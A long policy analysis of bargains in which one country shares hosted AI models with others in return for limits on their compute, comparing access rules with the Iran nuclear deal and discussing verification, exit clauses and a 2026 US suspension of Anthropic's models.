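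An expiry date determines what happens if nobody acts. In 1991 the National Academies proposed a "sunset" rule under which controls on a product would lapse automatically unless a government agency objected. The period would range from two years for products costing $4,000 or less to ten years for those costing $1 million or more. That rule would have freed the exporter by default, whereas an expiry date in the bargain would end C's access by default, which protects A from leaving old terms in place through neglect. But C would presumably want its training cap to lapse on the same day, and by then its chips would be far more productive than when it signed.

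Scheduled reviews would let the two sides correct the terms without starting again, but the record of the computer limits is discouraging. In January 1990 the Commerce Department said it would review its definition of a supercomputer every year. Five years later Goodman and colleagues found that reviews were infrequent and that the government tended to delay them until industry pressure grew. They recommended a review at least once a year, using a published method and reliable data. Congress later required the President to justify each change in writing, which produced the thin reports that GAO criticised. Reviews also bring back the disputes that fixed terms were meant to avoid, since C and A would have to agree on how much C's compute had grown.

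They could instead write the expected growth into the agreement. C's cap would start at 10^25 FLOP and fall 2.5-fold each year, with no measurement. If efficiency grew at the central rate, C would stay at the same level of ability. At the low rate, a run at the cap after three years would be worth only about a fifth as much as at signing, and C would feel cheated. At the high rate, it would be worth 27 times as much as at signing, which is too loose for A but much better than the 400-fold growth under a constant cap.

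A relative limit would need no forecast. The National Academies suggested controlling only the most powerful few per cent of computers at any time. A version for C might cap its training runs at 2% of the largest publicly disclosed run, which was about 10^25 FLOP in late 2025. The cap would rise whenever a developer disclosed a larger run. That would suit a provider that wants to stay ahead of C, but it would not keep C's models below any fixed level of ability.

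## Access terms tied to measured compute

A schedule fixed at signing protects country A only if the forecast behind it is right. A and country C could instead tie C's access to its measured compute, with terms that tighten as C's compute grows and loosen if it shrinks. Whether this is worth the disputes over measurement depends on what they choose to measure.

### Four possible rules

N is the number of C's chips that inspectors have counted, in H100-equivalents, and Q is the number of tokens C may use each month on the model that A hosts. N₀ and Q₀ are their values at signing, and N₀ is 10,000.

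- Chip-count rule: Q = Q₀ × N₀ / N. If C doubles its counted chips, it gets half as many tokens. Inspectors supply N, and nobody has to decide anything else.
- Effective-compute rule: Q = Q₀ × N₀ / (N × e^(gt)), where g is the growth rate of efficiency and t is the number of years since signing. Inspectors still count the chips, but a panel of experts from both countries also has to estimate g.
- Compute trigger: Q stays at Q₀ until N, or N × e^(gt), passes an agreed threshold, and then drops to zero. The two governments have to agree on who declares that C has crossed the threshold and how C can get its access back.
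- Ability trigger: Q stays at Q₀ until the best research agent C has built passes an agreed score on a test such as TasteVal, and then drops to zero. An independent laboratory runs the test on a fixed number of chips.

Thresholds are already familiar in AI policy. The American rental rule of November 2026 uses one, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The four would ban training runs at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

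Someone also needs the power to lower a threshold as efficiency improves. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a training threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests making such changes whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. A panel could estimate g from the same evidence.

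### The same three years under each rule

Suppose again that C declares 10,000 H100-equivalents, buys no more, and has another 3,000 that A doesn't know about. Efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and σ is 0.5. With the full quota, A's latest model gives C twice the research labour that the best open-weight model would, and a smaller quota adds proportionally less. For the ability trigger, suppose C's own agent starts at a quarter of the agreed score and doubles its score every six months.

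| Terms | What A measures | C's access after three years | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | Nothing | 100% | 67% in year three |
| Chip-count rule | 10,000 chips throughout | 100% | 67% in year three |
| Effective-compute rule | 158,000 of today's H100-equivalents (really 205,000) | 6% | 5% in year three |
| Trigger at 12,000 counted chips | 10,000 chips throughout | 100% | 67% in year three |
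| Trigger at 20,000 of effective compute | Threshold passed after nine months | None | 21% just before access ends |
| Ability trigger | Threshold passed after a year | None | 25% just before access ends |

Counting chips alone gives A the same result as a fixed quota. C's effective compute grows almost sixteenfold while its declared count stays at 10,000. The formula also omits C's 3,000 undeclared chips, so the trigger never fires even though C's real stock is above the 12,000-chip threshold on the day it signs.

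The effective-compute rule also fails to count the undeclared chips, but this matters much less because the quota shrinks so far. To keep its full quota, C would have to reduce its chip stock N to N₀ × e^(−gt), so that N × e^(gt) stays at N₀. At g = 0.92, C would have to give up about 60% of its remaining chips every year, since e^(−0.92) is about 0.40.

| Efficiency growth rate | Yearly fall in permitted stock | After one year | After two | After three |
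|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 34% | 6,600 | 4,300 | 2,800 |
| 0.92 | 60% | 4,000 | 1,600 | 630 |
| 2.02 | 87% | 1,300 | 180 | 23 |

Even the central figure may be too low. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, C would have to give up between 67% and 98% of its chips each year.

Errors in g weaken a quota less than they weaken a limit on chips. Doubling one input to research can at most double the output, whatever σ is. So if the full quota doubles C's research labour, 6% of the quota can raise C's progress by at most 6%. If the panel used a rate of 0.42 when the true rate was 2.02, C would still have 28% of its quota after three years, which could raise its progress by at most 28%.

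This reasoning treats the shared model only as extra labour. If the model also chose better experiments, as in the earlier TasteVal example, the uplift at σ = 0.5 would be 66% on the day C signed, and no rule tied to compute would prevent that.

### How the Iran deal combined three quantities

The closest precedent for an index of this kind is the nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under that deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other side lifted sanctions.

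Most of the limits concerned enrichment. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. The negotiators judged the limits by Iran's "breakout time", which is how long it would take to produce enough of this material for one weapon. In its simplest form:

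breakout time = enrichment work still to do / (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

Engineers measure uranium enrichment in separative work units (SWU). According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, enriching enough natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU, and Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuge did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, the 9,000 machines Iran was running before the deal would have needed six to seven months.

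Iran's stock of enriched uranium shortened its breakout time because less enrichment remained to be done. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the effort of enriching it to 90%. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium and more than 10,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, and analysts put its breakout time at two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

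American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that they could trade one quantity against another, for instance by letting Iran keep more uranium if it ran fewer centrifuges. They settled on limits of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years and 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for fifteen years. The Obama administration estimated the resulting breakout time at about twelve months.

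Analysts could dispute the calculation even with good data. Their estimates depended on how quickly they thought Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges and how many they expected to break. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear programmes, calculated that the estimate would fall from twelve months to seven if Iran brought its stored IR-2m machines back into use.

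### Why the deal also limited research

A cap on the number of centrifuges would have done little to limit Iran's enrichment if Iran could replace them with much better ones. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates two newer models at 3 to 5 SWU a year. With 5,060 machines of 5 SWU each, breakout time would fall from a year to about ten weeks.

The deal's *Annex I* therefore restricted how Iran could develop better centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium. It could run a single IR-5 and at most ten IR-4s together, and it had to wait eight and a half years before testing 30 machines of its most advanced models at once. After each test of those models, it had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together so testing produced no stockpile. Iran could design new centrifuges on computers, but it could not build a prototype without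 approval from the Joint Commission, a body representing all the parties.

From the eleventh year, the cap on Iran's centrifuges was to depend on their measured efficiency. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes the rule from a confidential Iranian plan that the Associated Press obtained that year. By the end of year 13, Iran could have 3,500 advanced centrifuges if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, or 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. Between those outputs, the number allowed was inversely proportional to the output per centrifuge, which kept the total at about 12,500 SWU a year. The two sides would adjust the number every eight months if measured performance changed.

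This has the same form as the effective-compute rule, with centrifuges in place of chips and SWU in place of efficiency. One flaw, which A and C could easily copy, was that the number of machines stopped falling at 2,500, so a centrifuge that did 6 SWU would have brought the total to 15,000 SWU. According to the Institute, this gave Iran a reason to make its centrifuges spin faster. If a bargain set a maximum value for g, C would have the same kind of incentive to exceed it.

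The plan was also far looser than a rule that holds effective compute constant. It allowed Iran's capacity to rise from about 5,000 SWU to 12,500 in three years, and the Institute estimated that Iran's breakout time would fall to four months by year 13.

### What happened after the United States left

The deal broke down before the indexed cap took effect. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019. By June 2020 it had more than 6,100 IR-1s enriching uranium, several hundred advanced machines, and 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six.

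The range was wide partly because analysts knew much less about how well the advanced centrifuges worked. A later estimate, Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, found that Iran's stock of 60% uranium could fuel five to eight weapons after at most two weeks of further enrichment.

The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that the figure measured Iran's capability, not its intent. Iran announced its breaches in advance, made them reversible, and said it would return to the limits in return for sanctions relief. A negotiator who looked only at the figure could have mistaken a bargaining tactic for a rush to build a bomb.

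Inspectors eventually lost the data behind the index as well. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had monitored the deal, still could not inspect the damaged sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November the IAEA did not know exactly where an underground enrichment site at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

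An index depends on measurements that require the inspected country's cooperation. If the bargain between A and C broke down, A would probably lose its count of C's chips when it most wanted one.

### Where the comparison with centrifuges fails

Better software can reach all of a country's chips almost at once, whereas better centrifuges spread slowly because a country has to build and install each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a developer can use a new training method in its next run, and that more efficient inference immediately lowers the cost of running a model. C can also get the method from a paper published in another country, but Iran would still have needed the machines after learning how a better centrifuge works.

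The restrictions on research would be harder to copy too. The deal allowed computer modelling and drew the line at prototypes, which are physical objects that inspectors can find. In AI research the computer program is the prototype, and testing it may take only a few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and asked how many of them researchers could have developed under various caps on compute. It found that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. (The improvements that help most at large scale may be an exception.)

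Nuclear inspectors could also monitor more than one kind of supply. Iran agreed to let them monitor its uranium ore for 25 years and the main moving parts of its centrifuges for 20, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both. C would also need a source for hidden chips, but once it had them, it could run them on ordinary electricity and data that it can copy.

Breakout time also had a clear end point, because the amount of uranium in one bomb is roughly known, but nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to build a dangerous model. Unlike sanctions relief, which does not enrich uranium, access to a strong model helps with AI research, so the access A gives C in return for restraint can raise the index.

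### Incentives to hide chips

Any rule that takes away access as the number of counted chips rises gives C a reason to hide chips. Critics of the Iran deal had the same worry about centrifuges. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published before negotiations ended, said there was little sign that Washington was demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out an undeclared stock.

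A sliding scale discourages concealment much better than a sharp cut-off. Suppose C buys 3,000 more chips. Under the chip-count rule, declaring them reduces its quota to 77%. If C hides them, it keeps the full quota unless A finds out, in which case it loses all access. C therefore gains by hiding them only if it thinks the chance of detection is below 23%. Under a trigger at 12,000 chips, C loses all access if it declares them, so it risks nothing more by hiding them unless A has added a further penalty.

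*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of two powers that agree to pause AI development, reaches a similar result. In its main example, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But that figure depends on payoffs Gan chose for illustration, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

### Disputes over the index

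C would want a low estimate of g, and A would want a high one. If g were set at 0.42, C would have 28% of its quota left after three years, compared with 0.2% at 2.02.

The Iran negotiators had an easier task, but arguments still arose. *Annex I* required the parties to agree on a procedure for measuring three types of centrifuge before the deal took effect. The permitted production of parts had to be "consistent" with Iran's plan, but nobody defined the word, and the Institute reported that Iran was already interpreting it more generously than its critics did.

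Analysts also disagreed about how efficient the IR-1 was. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends the assumption of 1 SWU a year partly because Iran had wanted to build up a large stock of uranium quickly, and so had little reason to hold its machines back. Under the effective-compute rule, C would have a reason to hold its machines back, because it would keep more access if it looked less efficient.

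The usual reply is that the parties can agree in advance on a procedure and on a default for when they fail to agree. The default matters at least as much as the procedure. The Iran deal let five of the Joint Commission's eight members settle a dispute over access to a suspected site. A and C have no such majority, so either could block a decision it disliked. C would benefit from prolonging a dispute if the old quota stayed in force, and A would benefit if access stopped. A quota that kept falling at a rate agreed at signing would give both sides less reason to stall.

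### The delay between growth and detection

C's effective compute keeps growing while inspectors work. At the central rate, it grows by about 6% in 24 days, the longest Iran could delay access to a suspected site under the deal. It grows by 25% in the 90 days between updates of the chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and by 85% in the eight months between adjustments in Iran's plan.

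A can allow for the delay by setting a lower trigger. If it wants to stop access at an effective compute of 20,000 and the measurements may be eight months old, it has to set the trigger at about 10,800. C starts at 10,000, so it would lose access within weeks. To make the threshold useful, the two sides would have to measure much more often.

Frequent measurement becomes more important as the agreement goes on. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a paused leader if it starts cheating on the first day. If it starts after a year it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries have kept adding chips, even though the visible gap between their models has not changed. An inspector who takes ten months to find a violation would be in time if the cheating began on the first day, but too late if it began a year into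 the pause. Gan concludes that a long agreement needs a response standard that tightens with time, an earlier end to the pause, or other safeguards.

More frequent checks also cost more. In the same example, both countries find the pause worth the cost of monitoring only until month 18.9. Halving that cost moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it means they never agree to pause. Gan presents these dates as an illustration, and they concern a full pause rather than shared access.

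A does have one advantage over the countries that dealt with Iran. It can cut off a hosted model in minutes, whereas restored sanctions take much longer to have an effect.

### Could tests of ability replace compute?

An ability trigger avoids many of these problems because it measures results. If undeclared chips or a secret training method improve C's research agents, the test score rises even if nobody knows why. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit training by the finished model's abilities, but used compute because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. That problem matters less here because A would be testing agents that C has already built.

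It is difficult to get C to submit its best agent, because C could keep that agent secret or train a weaker one for the test. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for limits that are easier to verify, partly because there is no specification of ability that would withstand such manipulation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using special hardware to verify caps on test results, but C's chips would have to contain that hardware.

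A and C would also have to decide which agents count as C's own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. C could therefore improve a downloaded model with little compute and call it foreign or domestic, whichever helped C. If the test counted downloaded models, C could lose its access just because someone else had released a better one.

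Timing is a problem for this trigger too. If TasteVal scores keep rising at their recent pace, an agent just below the threshold at one test could score almost four times the threshold six months later. The score also doesn't measure how many experiments C can run. With ten times as many chips, C could run the same agent on ten times as many experiments without scoring any higher.

### Rewarding a country for staying poor in compute

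Both compute rules give C the most access if it builds nothing. A country that buys chips for hospitals and schools would lose part of the service those hospitals and schools rely on. The effective-compute rule is harsher, because C loses 60% of its quota each year even if it buys no chips and all efficiency gains happen abroad.

If C has few alternatives, it is a weak answer for A to say that C accepts the terms voluntarily and still ends up with more than it would have had without them. A better answer is not to count compute that does little for AI research. The Iran deal similarly excluded Russian-supplied fuel for Russian-built reactors from its 300-kilogram limit. A could exclude chips in inspected buildings where slow connections prevent large training runs, though C could still use them for research agents and small experiments.

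Another answer is to tie C's access to its share of the two countries' combined compute. If efficiency improves equally in both, g cancels out and C loses access only if it adds chips faster than A. Like a relative cap on training runs, this protects A's lead but sets no ceiling on C's abilities, and the uplift could still rise above 60%.

The Iran deal also promised that the limits would end. Iran's programme was to undergo a "gradual evolution" towards a normal commercial one, and the other parties would eventually treat it like that of any other country without nuclear weapons. An equivalent promise would make the terms fairer to C, but A would have to honour it when C's chips were at their most productive.

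### Fixed, indexed and mixed terms

Finke compares ways to decide when an agreement should relax its limits on training. Fixed dates score high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, because the risk may not have changed by then. Conditions based on safety progress score high on accuracy but low on precedent. Finke surveyed treaties, including nuclear, naval and climate agreements, and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

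Access terms involve much the same choice, except that A wants to know when to tighten them.

| Terms | What A must measure to set access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota on one named model | C's use of the model | C has little reason to stay once open models catch up |
| Fixed quota on A's latest model | C's use of the model | Uplift rises as C's chips become more productive |
| Quota that falls on a schedule | C's use of the model | Hospitals lose access along with laboratories |
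| Chip-count rule | C's chips | Misses efficiency gains and undeclared chips |
| Effective-compute rule | C's chips and efficiency | Nobody can agree on g |
| Compute trigger | C's chips, and perhaps efficiency | Encourages C to hide chips near the threshold |
| Ability trigger | C's best research agent | C can hide the agent or weaken it |

A schedule achieves almost as much as the effective-compute rule. If A cuts C's quota by 60% a year without measuring anything, C has 6% left after three years, and the uplift from extra labour cannot exceed 6% even if C has secretly acquired a hundred thousand chips. Measuring C's compute would add very little protection. It would mainly help C, which could keep more access if efficiency grew more slowly than A had feared.

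This suggests a mixed design, with separate quotas for C's research and for the rest of its use. A could give hospitals, schools and ministries a fixed quota on its latest model, keep logs, and bar AI research under that quota. A second quota, for laboratories, could fall by 60% a year. C would have a reason to keep its promises as long as it valued the civilian service, and the two would not have to agree on g every year.

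The weak point is the boundary between the two quotas. If the civilian quota were as large as Q₀ and a tenth of it leaked to laboratories, the ceiling on uplift in the third year would rise from 6% to 16%. A would also need to stop laboratories from using a few queries to choose their most important experiments, which a token quota does badly.

This design would still use chip counts and ability tests, but as grounds for a review rather than as inputs to a formula. If inspectors found undeclared chips, or C's own agents improved unexpectedly, A could suspend the laboratory quota but leave the hospitals connected while the two sides investigated. A false alarm would then do much less harm, so A could act on weaker evidence.

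Finke also recommends a mixture, but for limits on training rather than for access. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. C's effective compute would grow by about a third in those four months at the central rate.

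## Whether either side keeps the bargain as scarcity fades

No court can force a powerful state to keep sharing its models or to keep its training runs small. Whatever terms countries A and B choose, their bargain lasts only while each prefers staying to leaving, and those preferences can change as B's compute grows.

### A model of sharing in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* uses a mathematical model to analyse almost exactly this trade between two competitors, a leader and a laggard. Whoever deploys the new technology gets most of the benefit, but the risks fall on everybody, so both sides have reason to hurry. They can race, or they can make a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The inspiration is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and get help with civilian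 nuclear power. The leader can later stop sharing, and the laggard can later resume racing. Nobody enforces the pact from outside, so it lasts only if each side fears how the other would respond to a breach.

A leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Suppose the laggard, B, is twelve months behind the leader, A, and stops developing frontier models for three years in return for yearly payments. If A carries on at its usual pace, B ends up four years behind, and A has little reason to make a fourth payment. B can foresee this in the first year and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard closer to the frontier, so it can still threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager conclude that sharing can therefore work where a promise of payment would not be credible.

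They also find that when technological pre-eminence brings large rewards, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example shows how the bargain can fail in either case. Let p be B's chance of winning if the race resumes, and let winning be worth 100 to either country. Sharing costs A 10, and continued access is worth 30 to B.

- A keeps sharing if a resumed race would cost it more than sharing does: 100p > 10, so p must be above 10%.
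- B keeps its promise if access is worth more than its chance of winning: 100p < 30, so p must be below 30%.

The bargain holds only if B is close enough behind that A has something to fear from breaking its word, but far enough behind that B would rather not race. Doubling the value of winning halves both limits, to 5% and 15%, which narrows this range.

The danger of racing changes the range. Suppose a resumed race would also lower each country's expected payoff by 10 because it raises the risk of a disaster. B would then leave only if its chance of winning exceeded 40%. But if that chance were below 10%, its threat to race would not be credible, because it would expect to lose more from the danger than it would gain from racing.

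Stafford and Trager show that such pacts don't require perfect monitoring by either side. That is encouraging because outsiders' chip counts are inaccurate, but each side still has to notice a serious breach in time to respond.

### Why a perfect safeguard would weaken the bargain

The compute scarcity safeguard is meant to ensure that access to A's model adds almost nothing to B's AI research. If it worked perfectly, the model would be much like a cash payment, valuable to B's hospitals but no help in keeping B's laboratories ready to resume the race. But the research uplift that A wants to avoid is part of what would give A a reason to keep the bargain, because it would help B resume the race if A broke its word.

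The problem is worst for Country C, which has 10,000 H100-equivalents. C has almost no chance of winning a race against A, so A could take C's restraint for granted and withdraw the model whenever sharing became inconvenient. An effective-compute rule that made C give up chips to keep its access would weaken C's position further.

B has a hundred times as many chips as C. Its leverage over A depends on which kind of scarcity fades. By the end of the earlier three-year projection, B can build far more capable models than it could at signing, but it has less than a fiftieth as many chips as A, down from a tenth, so its chance of winning might have fallen.

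The table applies the example's limits to three ways the agreement could go, with invented values for p.

| What happens to B's position | B's chance of winning a resumed race | Who gains by breaking the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps adding chips much faster than B | 5% | A |
| B keeps roughly its present share of compute | 20% | Neither |
| A pauses, or uplift and undeclared chips close the gap | 50% | B |

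In the first of these cases, a provider that worries about an absolute ceiling has another problem, because B might be able to build a model that endangers both countries even if it has no hope of winning. B would have little reason to build that model if it agreed about the danger, but otherwise it might leave the bargain because it wanted the model itself, whatever its chance in a race.

A recipient can also have leverage over the provider that doesn't come from its own AI. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes how the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. Washington wanted European help against China's control of critical minerals, and Europe is home to ASML, which makes advanced chipmaking equipment. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign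 the declaration, and his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. The EU obtained informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, but no guarantee of access. Such leverage might support a bargain with a compute-poor recipient, but here it was not enough to secure that guarantee.

### When a concession changes who is stronger

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used the same difficulty to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that expects to be stronger next year cannot commit now to not using that strength. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, especially if the shift in power will be large and fast. Fearon also studied bargaining over things that confer power, such as strategic territory, where each concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

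An access-for-restraint bargain shifts power in both directions. Access speeds up B's research, and restraint slows it down. If restraint costs B a share r of its normal pace and the uplift is u, B advances at (1 − r) × (1 + u) times that pace. The gap between the countries stays the same when

r = u / (1 + u)

At the 9% uplift from the earlier example with σ = 0.5, restraint that slowed B by 8% would keep the gap constant. At the 41% uplift for σ = 1, it would have to slow B by 29%. Milder restraint would bring B closer each year and tempt it to leave, while much harsher restraint would give A less and less reason to share. Neither side can measure the uplift or the slowdown well, so they would have to watch the gap and adjust the terms.

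They could also trade in small steps. If A renews B's quota each month after inspectors have visited B's data centres, neither side gains much by cheating on any one exchange. This works only if no single month's access is valuable enough to change who is stronger.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a harder version of the problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not crush them if AI gave it the power to do so. It separates costly signals, which show a state's intentions or change its incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible. In the bargain, A could send a costly signal by paying B a large deposit that B would keep if A cut off the service. A could offer a stronger assurance, a foreclosure guarantee, by leaving a copy of the weights with a neutral country, which would release it to B if A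 broke its word. But A would then have to trust the neutral country's security, and A might have stopped the service because of B's own conduct.

### What a provider can take back

After a hosted service ends, B's laboratories still have the software that the agents wrote, the experimental results, and any student model they trained on A's answers. In the earlier example, two years of access put B about two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been if σ = 0.5, and ten months ahead if σ = 1. A cut-off prevents further gains but does not reverse earlier ones, so a later cut-off is a weaker punishment.

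A can also make hosted access worse without ending it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic limited how much Fable would help users develop frontier language models. It first planned to pass such requests to a weaker model without telling the user, but abandoned the secrecy after a backlash. The company said it was worried about accelerating AI development, while critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

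A provider under a bargain could have both motives. If B doesn't notice that the service has got worse, it won't know it has grounds to retaliate. B would need to test the hosted model regularly on problems A had not seen, much as A needs to inspect B's chips.

Handing over the weights reverses the commitment problem. B can run copies for as long as it has chips, so it no longer has to fear losing the model, but A can now withhold only the next model. A series of deliveries, perhaps one every six months, would restore some of A's influence, because open-weight models will probably catch up with each delivery within a year, so B would still want the next one. Each delivery would still be a much larger concession than a month of hosted access, and A could not undo it if B abandoned the bargain the next day.

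### The suspension of June 2026

The American order against Anthropic's models on Friday, 12 June 2026 shows how little warning a recipient may get. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

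The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but foreign partners were still waiting.

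Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, as conditions of the restored access, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the limits if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. A foreign government could therefore lose access because of a dispute it had no part in.

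Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Austria wanted the EU to consider hosting Anthropic. Moving only the servers to Europe would not have kept the models available in June, because the order covered foreign users everywhere and Anthropic would still have been an American company.

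Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He sees the order as a hurried reaction by officials who had no other tool, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. The suspension also hurt American customers, which supports his point. A provider that earns a lot from a service has a reason to keep it running, though a small recipient like C would bring in too little revenue for this to matter much.

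The suspension shows that the United States government can override a company's commitments within hours and that even allies may have no say. A recipient that saw this would want a contract with the government as well as the company. The suspension does not show that the United States would break a formal bargain, because it had not promised Europe these models in return for restraint.

The recipient would probably also want an alternative to A's models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that losing access overnight pushes other countries towards models of their own and open-weight ones. Cutting off access, or even threatening to, could therefore make the next cut-off less harmful to the recipient. It would also weaken the restraint A wanted in return, since a country that wants secure access has more reason to develop its own models.

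### Notice and exit

With an exit clause, a member can give notice that it is leaving instead of suddenly breaking the agreement. Finke bases the four-month notice period on the danger that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up with the members and starts building a data centre for those chips. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. But Finke also warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs.

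History gives some support to both views. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, bound its members for about 14 years and then required two years' notice to leave. Finke regards it as relatively successful, although several parties violated it in letter or spirit before Japan gave notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but let a party leave over "extraordinary events", and the United States did so in 2002. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, before the treaty expired, and accused the United States of non-compliance.

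Finke places four months at the 28th percentile among the notice periods of 86 treaties, which is fairly short. In the access bargain, a four-month notice period would protect the two sides unequally. A can end a hosted service in minutes, while B needs about a hundred days to finish a large training run, on top of the time to prepare it. If A had to keep the service going for four months after giving notice, B could train roughly one replacement model. If B gave notice, its laboratories could use four more months of full access to collect as many answers as the quota allowed. A reasonable clause would keep hospitals and ministries connected but end laboratory access on the day B announced its departure. It would also free B from its training cap as soon as A stopped the service without notice.

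Finke points out that if the bargain has a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal can use the final months to prepare for faster development. B could stay under its cap while it built data centres, collected training data and planned a much larger run for the day after expiry.

### What deters the recipient once compute is plentiful

B gives up more by keeping to the cap as it gets more chips. At signing, B could use its whole stock for a hundred days to do a training run 3.5 times the size of the cap. Three years later, with 2.5 million H100-equivalents, it could do one 8.6 times the size of the cap. At the pace of progress used earlier to compare leaders and followers, the cap would set B back about six months at signing and eleven months after three years. If B would put only a third of its chips into one run, the delay would grow from less than a month to about five months.

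As B's compute grows, the value of access might not keep up with what B gives up through restraint. Open-weight models follow public frontier models within months, so if A shares only its public models, B could start with a good deal and end with a poor one. A could offer a stronger, unreleased model to keep B in the agreement, but B would then get the most valuable access when it had the most compute to exploit it.

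Losing the service would still hurt B, because its hospitals and ministries would have to move to other models, repeat their testing and perhaps provide the chips to run them. This penalty grows as more of B's public services come to depend on A, unless B keeps an open-weight model ready as a substitute. After the June suspension, a prudent government would keep one ready from the start.

A could also stop selling chips to B. That would slow the growth of B's compute, but B would keep the chips it had already installed and could go on making its own. Sanctions could extend beyond AI, though the Iran case shows that restoring them does not guarantee a return to the agreed limits.

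Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, because the material penalties would be minor. Reputation matters most to a country that still needs to trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would need to. B might therefore care least about its reputation when leaving the bargain became most attractive.

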